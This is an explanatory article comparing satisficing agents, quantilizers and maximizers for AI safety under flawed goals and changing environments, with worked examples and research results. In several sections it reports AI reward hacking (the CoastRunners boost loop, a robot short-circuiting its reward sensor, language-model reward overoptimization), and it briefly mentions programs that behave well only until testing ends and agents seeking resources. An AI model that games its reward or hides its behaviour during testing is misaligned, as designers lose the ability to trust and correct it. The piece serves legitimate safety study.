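# Are satisficing agents safer than optimizers when the environment changes?

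## What are satisficers, quantilizers and nonstationary environments?

A satisficing agent accepts any option that is good enough. An optimizing agent, or maximizer, picks the option with the highest expected score by its own measure. The agent may be a program choosing its next action or a person looking for a flat. The word *satisfice* blends "satisfy" and "suffice".

AI researchers took up the contrast between satisficing and optimizing because designers can rarely write down everything they want. Designers instead give a system a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real aim, and a system that maximizes the proxy may produce results nobody intended. Some researchers therefore argue for agents that stop short of maximizing. They claim that such agents do less harm when the goal is wrong and cope better when the world changes. Writers often combine the two claims, although evidence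 for one is not evidence for the other.

### Simon's organism and its surroundings

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, gave satisficing its name in a 1956 paper. He criticized the "economic man" of the textbooks, whom he had described a year earlier in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* as someone who knows the relevant facts about his environment, has stable preferences, and can work out which course of action ranks highest on his own scale. Psychologists' theories of learning assumed far less knowledge and calculation. In the few situations where anyone had compared the two, the learning theories fitted actual behaviour rather better. Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to get by but fall far short of maximizing.

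The 1955 article dealt mostly with the chooser. In the 1956 paper, Simon also considered the chooser's surroundings, and asked how simple an organism's way of choosing could be and still produce the broad features of adaptive behaviour. For example, an organism might wander until it finds food, eat its fill and then rest, without comparing one heap of food with another. Whether this rule keeps it alive depends on how plentiful food is, how far ahead the organism can see and how long it can go between meals. An organism that survives by this rule on a rich plain would starve on a barren one.

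This is why Simon tied satisficing to the structure of the environment. A simple rule can work because regularities in the world make a cleverer rule unnecessary. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts that structure among the most important factors in Simon's theory and cites his later story of an ant that uses the terrain to make its navigation easier. On this reading, an explanation of behaviour has to cover both the organism and its environment. The organism's inner make-up stays the same across environments and limits how well it can adapt to any of them, while the environment determines how much it has to adapt.

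Whether a satisficing rule is good or bad therefore depends on the environment. Simon's argument does not imply that a rule suited to one environment will suit the next.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of work and finds two largely separate traditions. One studies choice under risk, where the chooser knows every possible outcome and its probability. In that setting, optimization is the standard and satisficing typically does worse. The other studies problems where nobody can identify the best option, either because the calculation is too large (chess has about 10^120 possible games) or because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. Satisficing can beat more elaborate methods on these problems. The paper also quotes Simon's 1959 remark that to predict what an organism will do in a complex and rapidly changing environment,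 "it is not enough to know its ..."; one must also know how it adapts. Similarly, calling an agent a "satisficer" describes when it stops looking but not how it revises its opinions.

### Three agents with one name

The term "satisficer" covers at least three kinds of agent, which can behave very differently when offered the same choice. Below, U is the utility of an outcome (the agent's own score for it), E[U] is expected utility (the average of U weighted by probability), and s is the threshold, the score that counts as good enough. Psychologists call the threshold an aspiration level.

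**The search-and-stop satisficer**, which comes from Simon, examines options one at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches s. Artinger and colleagues describe the model as having two parts, an aspiration level and a search, and Simon allowed some freedom in both. A house-hunter may hold separate thresholds for price, floor size and location without combining them into one score, and may lower a threshold after repeated disappointments. People do behave somewhat like this. *A simple satisficing model*, a study of how people choose, cites experiments by Caplin and colleagues in which participants short of time tended to take the first option that met their aspiration level. An eye-tracking study by Stüttgen and colleagues found that participants stopped looking at new alternatives once they had found a satisfactory one. The option such an agent chooses depends on the order in which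 it meets its options, which is part of the search and not of the agent's goal.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) defines an **expected-utility satisficer** as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a threshold s. This definition doesn't involve search. In effect, the agent scores each option by min(E[U], s), the smaller of the option's expected utility and the threshold. In Armstrong's example, an agent gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a threshold of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure of having built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

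**The capped-utility satisficer** applies the ceiling s to each outcome's utility before taking the average, so it maximizes E[min(U, s)].

The two formulas look almost alike, but a commenter under Armstrong's post found a gamble for which they give different results. Suppose an agent with a target of 9 can have either nine paperclips for certain or a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips and otherwise none. The gamble's expected number of paperclips is 10^-100 × 10^101 = 10, which is above 9, so the expected-utility satisficer accepts it as readily as the nine certain paperclips. The capped-utility satisficer counts the prize as only 9, so the gamble's expected utility is 9 × 10^-100, or practically zero, and it takes the nine certain paperclips.

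The two satisficers also differ with less extreme numbers. Given a choice between a 90% chance of a million paperclips (otherwise none) and twenty for certain, the expected-utility satisficer is again indifferent, while the capped-utility satisficer scores the gamble at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the sure thing at 9. In general, E[min(U, s)] never exceeds min(E[U], s). Capping each outcome, rather than the average, prevents a huge success in one possible world from offsetting failure in all the others.

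That seems to favour the capped-utility satisficer, but its weakness is that it is still a maximizer. Armstrong calls it "a maximiser with a bounded utility function". Suppose it is 99% sure that it has nine paperclips and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has none. Its expected score is 8.91, and it can still gain 0.09 by checking. So it keeps checking, and it has a reason to acquire resources if they would make it slightly more certain.

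The expected-utility satisficer does stop, but its definition leaves open what it does on the way. Several options will usually pass, and nothing in the formula picks among them. A maximizer faces this problem only when two options tie exactly for first place, which is rare. For a satisficer ties are the normal case, and a dangerous plan that clears the threshold is as acceptable as a harmless one. (Armstrong's main argument is that turning itself into a maximizer may be among the plans that pass.)

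### Quantilizers and other mild optimizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over actions that the designers trust. This is usually modelled on human behaviour, with each action weighted by how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

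In an invented example, people choose action A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 19% and a strange action D only 1%, while the agent estimates that D has the highest utility, followed by C, B and A. A maximizer takes D every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 collects probability from the top of the ranking until it has 10%, which includes all of D's 1% and 9 of C's 19 percentage points. It then rescales these to total 100%, so it chooses D 10% of the time and C 90%. D is ten times as likely as it was among people, which is the maximum increase when q = 0.1.

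*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the general rule that a quantilizer takes no action with more than 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. Taylor's bound on expected cost follows from this rule. It also means that the agent never takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it comes to choose the best action in that distribution.

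MIRI presents the quantilizer as a kind of satisficer, but a quantilizer has no threshold in Simon's sense. The top tenth is a relative standard, and this difference matters a good deal when the environment changes. If every option became worse by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and the quantilizer would behave as before, whereas an agent that requires a score of at least 6 might find nothing to accept.

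*Mild optimizer* is the broader term for any agent whose design limits how hard it tries to raise its score. Quantilizers and satisficers are both examples, though the capped-utility satisficer is a doubtful one, because it seeks no more utility than the cap but puts unlimited effort into making sure it reaches the cap. Most work on these agents is theoretical. The reference entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, although Carey trained approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks.

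### How an environment can change

An environment is nonstationary if its rewards or its dynamics (the way one situation leads to another) change over time. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, point out that probability theorists call a process "stationary" if its statistical pattern stays the same over time, even if its value keeps changing. An environment can therefore be stationary in that sense even though the agent in it faces changing rewards or dynamics.

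"The environment changes" covers several quite different situations. A trading program can serve to tell them apart.

- **Abrupt switch.** The exchange rewrites its fee rules overnight, and strategies that paid yesterday lose money today. Theorists measure this sort of change by counting the switches.
- **Gradual drift.** An industry declines over some years, and a strategy built on it earns a little less each month. Here the usual measure is the total amount of movement in average rewards.
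- **One-off shift between training and use.** The designers tuned the program on ten calm years and then let it loose in a crisis. The market may hold perfectly steady afterwards; the trouble is the gap between the two sets of conditions, which researchers call distribution shift.
- **Change that the agent causes.** The program trades in such volume that its own orders move the prices. Taylor's abstract has the extreme case, a maximizer that sets out to win money on the stock market and crashes it.
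- **Change by an adversary.** Other traders work out the program's habits and position themselves to exploit them.

Most of the mathematics covers only part of this list. Min and Russo study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. They assume that the agent's actions don't influence how the environment changes. This is reasonable for a website choosing which advertisement to show, but it excludes the trader who moves the market. They also say that strong performance is impossible when change is adversarial, which in this literature often means the worst sequence of changes that could occur, whether or not anyone is behind it. An older type of result allows the environment to change freely, but the agent only has to match the best single fixed action, chosen with hindsight.

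How much an environment changes is also a poor guide to how hard it is to perform well in. Min and Russo give an example with two arms, where each arm's average reward is the sum of a fast-changing part that both arms share and a slow-changing part of its own. Over 1,000 periods, the rewards vary widely, but which arm is better changes only five times. When Min and Russo ran several learning algorithms in such environments, how far the algorithms fell short of the best arm depended on how fast the individual parts changed, and hardly at all on how fast the shared part did.

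A maximizer only needs to know which arm is best, so it can ignore changes in reward that all arms share. A quantilizer can ignore them too if its base distribution stays fixed. A satisficer with a fixed threshold is more fragile to these changes. It keeps searching in vain if every arm falls below the threshold, and it may settle on the worst arm if they all rise above it.

It also matters whether the agent has a model of the change. Min and Russo's decision-maker cannot see the state of the environment but knows the probabilities by which it evolves. Artinger and colleagues would call this risk, and optimization remains the benchmark there. Their case for satisficing applies when the decision-maker cannot list the possibilities. A changing environment is therefore a reason to satisfice only if the agent could not have included that kind of change in its calculations.

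### Safety and robustness

Here, *safety* concerns how much harm an agent can do, especially when its goal is wrong. *Robustness* is how well it keeps performing when conditions differ from those it was built for.

Carey writes what the designers really want as U* = U + I. The explicit reward U is the score they gave the agent, and the implicit reward I is everything they cared about but left out. Taylor and Carey worry about safety failures in which I is hugely negative while U is high. Robustness can refer to either U or U*. An agent may keep U high through every change in its environment without keeping I high.

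Carey cites a program that, while being trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, learned to circle endlessly and hit the same boost because this scored more points than finishing the race. A more robust version that could still find a boost to circle after somebody redrew the course and altered the currents would cope better with change, but it would be no closer to doing what its designers wanted. In a system with real power, this kind of robustness makes a wrong goal worse because fewer disturbances will stop the system from pursuing it.

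Conversely, an agent that switches itself off whenever it meets something unfamiliar can do little damage after a change, but it also does no work. Whether that is acceptable depends on the job. Switching off is fine for a program that recommends films but terrible for one that is flying an aircraft, because stopping would itself cause harm.

The two properties overlap in one case, which is probably why people confuse them. A score that was accurate when the designers wrote it can become wrong because the world has changed. The failure to keep up then becomes a failure of the goal, and an agent that pursues the outdated score hard is dangerous as well as mistaken.

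### Four plans

We can compare these types of agent with a small example. An agent has four plans, equally likely under the base distribution. Its estimates of the plans' values were accurate until the environment changed, and it has not updated them.

| Plan | Estimated value | True value after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 2 |
| D | 20 | −50 |

The maximizer picks D and gets −50. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 draws at random from the top half of the ranking, C and D, and averages (2 − 50)/2 = −24. A search-and-stop satisficer with a threshold of 6 rejects A and takes whichever of the other three plans it comes to first. It gets 6 from B, which the change did not affect, 2 from C, or −50 from D. If the plans are in random order, it averages −14.

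After the change, the mild optimizers do better on average than the maximizer, but both can still get the worst outcome. The maximizer is certain to get it, the quantilizer has a one in two chance, and a satisficer that searches in random order has a one in three chance. A satisficer that always examines D first has no protection. Sampling from the base distribution, with no optimization, averages −9.75, which is better than all three. Before the change, it was the worst of the four, averaging 9 against the maximizer's 20.

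If the estimates are treated as certain, the other two satisficers are indifferent among B, C and D, so their definitions don't determine which one they choose. But suppose the agent had known that D's 20 was an average of two equally likely outcomes, 46 and −6. The expected-utility satisficer would still accept D. The capped-utility satisficer would count the 46 as 6, score D at (6 − 6)/2 = 0 and reject it, thereby avoiding the −50. It would avoid that loss only because it already knew D was risky, since the cap doesn't protect against a danger that is missing from the estimates.

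The result also depends heavily on which plan goes bad. If the true values after the change were instead 3, 2, −50 and 20, the maximizer would still get 20, the quantilizer would average −15, and the satisficer might choose C and get −50. Mild optimization helps in the first version because the plan with the highest estimate is also the one whose estimate is most wrong. The example supports a general lesson only if there is reason to expect that pattern.

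All of this assumes that the agent keeps using its old estimates. If each agent has the correct values from the table (3, 6, 2 and −50), the maximizer switches to B and gets 6. The satisficer also chooses B, whatever order it searches in. The quantilizer now draws from A and B, so it averages 4.5, the lowest of the three.

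## Why would settling for less limit the harm from a wrong goal?

In the example of the four plans, mild optimization limited the damage because the plan with the highest estimate was also the one whose estimate was most wrong. This pattern is common, and it can happen whenever the score is flawed, even if the environment stays the same, because searching for the highest score favors options whose scores are too high.

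### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Garrabrant had set out a year earlier. Limiting optimization helps much more with some of these mechanisms than with others.

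*Regressional* Goodhart comes from imperfect correlation between the score and the true goal. A coach who picks a basketball team on height alone will probably do better than one who picks at random, but the team will play less well than its height suggests. The winner's curse is a similar effect in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item. The remedy is a better estimate. Suppose true values cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the true value plus or minus 10 with even odds. A score of 9.3 then almost certainly means a true value of −0.7, because the alternative is 19.3. An agent that makes this correction can safely maximize the corrected estimate, whereas merely settling for a lower score reduces the shortfall but also gives up some of the real gain.

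*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated but raising the score doesn't raise the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton give an example from language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, a system that selects for length gets longer answers of the same quality. A satisficer wastes less effort on raising such a score than a maximizer does, but doing so doesn't advance the goal at any threshold.

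In *extremal* Goodhart, the score tracks the goal among ordinary options but not among extreme ones. In CoastRunners, for example, more points went with more progress on ordinary laps, but the loop of endless boosts lay outside that range. Limited optimization can help most in this case, because an agent that stays among typical options stays where the score tracks the goal. Demski and Garrabrant warn that weak optimization may not reveal the problem, so a score can seem reliable until an agent is strong enough to leave the ordinary range.

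*Adversarial* Goodhart involves deliberate manipulation of the score. The manipulator may be an outsider or one of the options being scored. For example, a search through a rich enough space of programs can find one that behaves well until testing is over. Choosing at random among good options helps if manipulative ones are rare, but not if an adversary can add many options that look acceptable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect their experiments to capture this form, because their models were too weak to manipulate anything, and they advised caution in extrapolating from the results.

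As optimization increases, the four forms appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. The safety case for mild optimization rests mostly on the extremal form and on adversarial cases where the bad options are rare.

### The quantilizer's bound

Taylor's quantilizer turns the idea of staying among typical options into a guarantee. D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) is the harm from the action that the agent's utility function leaves out. c(a) is never negative.

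The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked part of the distribution, keeps a fraction q, and scales that fraction up by 1/q so that the probabilities again total 1. An action wholly inside the top fraction therefore gets exactly D(a)/q, and an action wholly outside it gets nothing. An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its probability, so it gets less than D(a)/q. In every case:

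Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality, because c(a) is not negative:

Q(a) × c(a) ≤ D(a) × c(a)/q

Adding this up over all actions gives the expected cost on each side:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose that people doing a certain job choose a disastrous action once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then causes a disaster at most once in 1,000 times. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top tenth. If disasters are unrelated to rank, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. A maximizer causes a disaster every time if a disastrous action ranks first.

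The designers don't need to know the cost function, but they do need to believe that ordinary behaviour rarely incurs much cost. Taylor showed that among all agents that raise no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility. An agent that exceeds this limit for some action loses the guarantee, because all the hidden cost could come from that action.

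Demski and Garrabrant use the same reasoning to keep the error within a chosen limit. If the score overestimates actions by at most c on average under the trusted distribution, it overestimates the top fraction f by at most c/f on average, so designers who can tolerate an error of r should set f = c/r. They doubt that this is easy in practice. Designers have to supply the trusted distribution, estimate c and choose r, and if they keep lowering f, performance will appear to improve until it fails, possibly without warning.

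The bound is also weaker over a series of decisions. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the possible increases in probability multiply across decisions. An agent that quantilizes ten separate decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10^10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the bound hardly limits a harm that takes ten coordinated steps. Quantilizing once, over complete plans, avoids this multiplication.

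A plain satisficer has no such bound because its definition contains no base distribution. If the disastrous action reaches the threshold, the agent may take it every time rather than 1 time in 10,000. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it admits more actions without excluding any that already passed.

The way some satisficers search does limit their expected harm. Suppose the agent draws options at random from the base distribution and stops at the first one that passes its threshold. If a fraction p of the distribution passes, the agent chooses each passing option a with probability D(a)/p, exactly as a quantilizer with q = p would. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/p times that of a random draw from the base distribution. This limit is ten times if one option in ten passes, but 10,000 times if only one in 10,000 does, which makes the guarantee worthless in the example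 above. A satisficer that gets its options from a powerful planner rather than from a trusted distribution has no guarantee at any threshold.

### When imitation or maximizing has the better guarantee

A bound on harm doesn't show that quantilizing is worthwhile, since imitating people would do even less harm. Carey asked which strategy guarantees the best overall performance U*, the sum of the explicit reward U and the omitted part I. He assumed that the human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that I averages no worse than −k across them. For example, a teacher may forget to mention a rule but mostly follow it. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the omitted part can be.

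If the omitted part can only do harm (I is never above zero), a quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its average score minus k/q. Suppose human actions score 10 on average and the top tenth score 14. With k = 0.1, imitation guarantees 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 14 − 1 = 13. With k = 1, imitation guarantees 9 and the quantilizer only 4. At q = 0.1, quantilizing gives a better guarantee than imitation only if it raises the average score by more than 9k. A maximizer has no guaranteed minimum, because all the hidden harm may come from the action it picks.

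Benefits omitted from the written goal also weaken the quantilizer's guarantee. If the omitted part can be as high as c, Carey's bound falls by a further (1 − q)c/q, or 9c for q = 0.1. The demonstrations may look harmless on average only because large omitted benefits offset large omitted losses. The quantilizer may then discard the actions with the benefits and keep the ones with the losses.

If instead the losses have a limit and the benefits have none, either the maximizer or the imitator has the best guarantee, never a quantilizer between them. If neither has a limit, only the imitator has a guaranteed minimum outcome. An agent with broad powers to do good and harm seems closest to this last case, so the quantilizer's advantage applies only to narrower tasks. Carey also found that maximizing a weighted sum of score and human-likeness doesn't provide the same protection as quantilizing.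 An agent that does this can still cause unlimited harm, because it puts all its probability on one action.

His experiments matched the theory only loosely. In one, a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, while the designers wanted it to stay up and move ahead. In another, a car between two hills scored points for being far to the right, but was supposed to reach the finish quickly. In the third, a pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true performance. Plain imitation also beat those agents, so outperforming a maximizer with a bad goal is a low standard. Compared with imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car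 and the pinball table. Pinball was the only task for which the guarantee held in theory.

### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. Without assumptions about where the errors lie, the robot can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. They proved that no agent can do well without such assumptions, since every agent's worst-case regret (the true reward it misses) is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

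They then assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that good states are plentiful, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Their quantilising agent explores until it has seen every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least δ, picks one uniformly at random and stays there. Since δ is a fixed score, this agent is also a satisficer.

Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues set the reward threshold δ to 1 − √(1/1,000), or about 0.97, and under their assumptions about 32 states meet it. At most one of these is corrupt, so the agent has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of picking it, and otherwise earns a true reward of at least 0.97. Its long-run regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have regret close to 1, and so can one that reasons about possible corruption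 and maximizes its best guess of the true reward.

An experiment tested the idea on a small grid with one corrupt tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0) and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps each. The table gives the average true reward.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning (a standard maximizing learner) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
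| Softmax Q-learning (favours high-value actions at random) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

An even draw among the passing tiles would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The agents came close to that with two or four goals but fell well short with one. Results also varied widely, with standard deviations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in most of the quantilising runs, because an agent that draws the corrupt tile stays there.

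The softmax result shows that randomness alone isn't enough. If many actions lead to the corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, an agent that randomizes over actions still ends up in the corrupt state most of the time. The quantilising agent instead randomizes over which state to go to. Everitt and colleagues described a general version for environments where an agent can't stay in one state, but said it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

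### Best-of-N sampling in language models

Language models provide a much larger test, because developers routinely train or steer them with a flawed score. The score comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers can fine-tune the language model to raise this score, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can instead leave the model unchanged and use *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

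Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when this optimization goes too far. Since people can't judge millions of answers, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained proxy models on its preferences. As optimization against the proxy increased, the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking.

Best-of-N is similar to quantilization. An answer can be chosen only if the model draws it, and the chance that N draws include a given answer is at most N times its base probability. Taylor's bound therefore applies to best-of-N, with N in place of 1/q. With N = 10, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers can rise to at most once in 1,000. With N = 8,192, the limit is 82%, which is too high to offer useful protection. A quantilizer with the same limit scores higher on the proxy. With q = 0.1, its answer is on average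 at the 95th percentile of the proxy score, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how N affects true quality. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit on the shortfall from a good comparison policy is:

C/N + √(N × ε²)

C measures how rarely the base model produces the comparison policy's answers. The C/N term shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other term grows, because more draws are more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates. This other term comes from applying Taylor's bound to the squared error. The expected squared error rises by at most a factor of N, and taking the square root converts it back to an ordinary error.

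Huang and colleagues proved that the shortfall grows this way in some cases. Even with the ideal N, best-of-N can have a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001, ignoring constants.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, computes a cut-off from the scores of the sampled answers. It then goes through the answers one by one, rejecting those below the cut-off and accepting those above it with a probability that rises in proportion to how far they exceed it. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base model, whatever its score. The method resembles a quantilizer with a gradual cut-off. A separate setting, β, determines how cautious the method is, so drawing more samples takes more computing time but doesn't reduce the guarantee below a fixed level.

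The next table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, taking the top answer was worse than not optimizing, and the cautious method avoided that loss, but it had no advantage with the two largest. Across the other mathematics and science tests, the cautious method tended to do better on average, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β but didn't tune N.

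Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, examined softer versions of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with a parameter λ controlling how strongly it favours higher scores. At λ = 0 every sampled answer has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Khalaf and colleagues proved that for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, true reward either moves in one direction as optimization increases or reverses exactly once, so it has at most one peak. They call this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", which is too strong, because the theorem also allows true reward to improve steadily.

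In a synthetic test, a small language model wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt, and the proxy agreed with the true reward except among the answers it scored highest. When the disagreement affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a second test, with trained proxy models and 800 prompts, tuning λ again found the peak in true reward. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which means using the base model unchanged.

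The tuning algorithm needs true rewards for a sample of answers. This requirement is reasonable when an accurate judge exists but is impractical to consult every time. The algorithm doesn't help when the designers have no accurate judge, which is the case that worries Taylor.

Work from 2026 has not settled on one remedy. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measured success by win-rate, the chance that an answer beats another in a direct comparison, because that is closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models. Best-of-N can still suffer from reward hacking by this measure, but they give a simple variant that provably removes it while keeping optimal statistical performance. They also prove that earlier methods are suboptimal. Block also worked on the 2025 paper, so the ranking of methods evidently depends on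 the measure of success. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the reward estimates pessimistic but still chooses the top answer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and calibrates their weights, which reduced reward hacking on visual questions and mathematical reasoning.

### When a penalty for straying is not enough

RLHF usually limits optimization in another way. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence between the new model and the base model. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new model and its probability under the base model, averaged over the new model's outputs. The penalty resembles the quantilizer's bound, but it restricts this average rather than the largest increase in any output's probability.

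In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true value plus error and ask how often the error is enormous. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. They show that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

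Suppose the base model has a 10^-12 chance of producing an answer that the reward model scores at a million, and its ordinary answers score around zero. A policy that gives this answer once in 100,000 times raises the average score by 10. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.00016, because it behaves normally the rest of the time. If the base model's scores had an exponential tail, a score of a million would be so rare that the same policy would have a divergence of about 10.

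That policy made the freak answer ten million times more likely, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have made it at most ten times more likely. This difference would matter a great deal if the answer were dangerous as well as overrated, but it would barely affect the KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues mostly analyse a milder failure, in which true value ends up no better than the base model's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing is useless, and distinguish it from the strong law, where over-optimizing is harmful. Like Kwa and colleagues, they prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

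The result extends to a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back to that of the base distribution. This happens because nearly every option that passes a very high threshold does so because of a huge error. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true value without limit. So a modest threshold can be more useful as well as safer, but only when large errors are common enough.

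A bounded reward prevents this kind of failure if the bound applies to each outcome, as it does for the capped-utility satisficer. Bounding the average reward, as the expected-utility satisficer does, makes the problem worse when combined with a KL penalty. Once the average is near its ceiling, the agent can gain only by reducing the penalty, which it does most effectively by behaving like the base model except for a rare, enormous error.

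Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by sampling scores from two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They expect that future reward sources could have heavier tails, and they acknowledge that error and true value probably aren't independent in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment that doesn't assume independence.

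Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the square of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. When the range of possible rewards is ten times the penalty's weight, a KL penalty can let an answer become around e^10, or 22,000, times more likely, while the chi-squared penalty limits the increase to roughly tenfold. Their guarantee assumes that rewards lie within a fixed range, so it doesn't cover the unbounded errors that Kwa and colleagues describe.

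## Does the quantilizer's guarantee survive a change in the environment?

Taylor's bound limits a quantilizer's expected harm to 1/q times the harm its base distribution would cause. The factor 1/q comes from how the agent draws its actions, so it stays the same when the environment changes. But the harm from the base distribution depends on the environment and can rise suddenly, which would raise the limit too.

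### What happens to the bound

In the earlier example, ordinary behaviour led to a disaster once in 10,000 times, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 caused one at most once in 1,000 times. If the environment changes so that the same behaviour leads to a disaster once in 100 times, the quantilizer still makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The proof therefore still works with the new harms in place of the old ones, but the limit rises to 1 in 10. With q = 0.01, the limit would rise from a probability of 1 in 100 to a probability of 1, so it would no longer rule anything out.

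Changing q can't fix this. If the designers insist on at most one disaster in 1,000, they now need an agent that is safer than the base distribution, and even the most cautious setting, q = 1, only matches it.

How far the base rate rises depends on whether the base distribution records what people did or predicts what they would do in the present conditions. Suppose designers build one from recordings of people driving on dry roads. If it is a fixed list of what those drivers did, it will contain the same speeds on the first icy morning, and the harm will rise sharply. If it is a predictive model, it can predict that people would slow down on ice, and the harm may barely rise. But the model would have to predict people correctly in conditions it has little data about, which is hard.

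A change can also make ordinary actions more consequential. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, a routine sell order is harmless on most days but might cause harm in a market panic.

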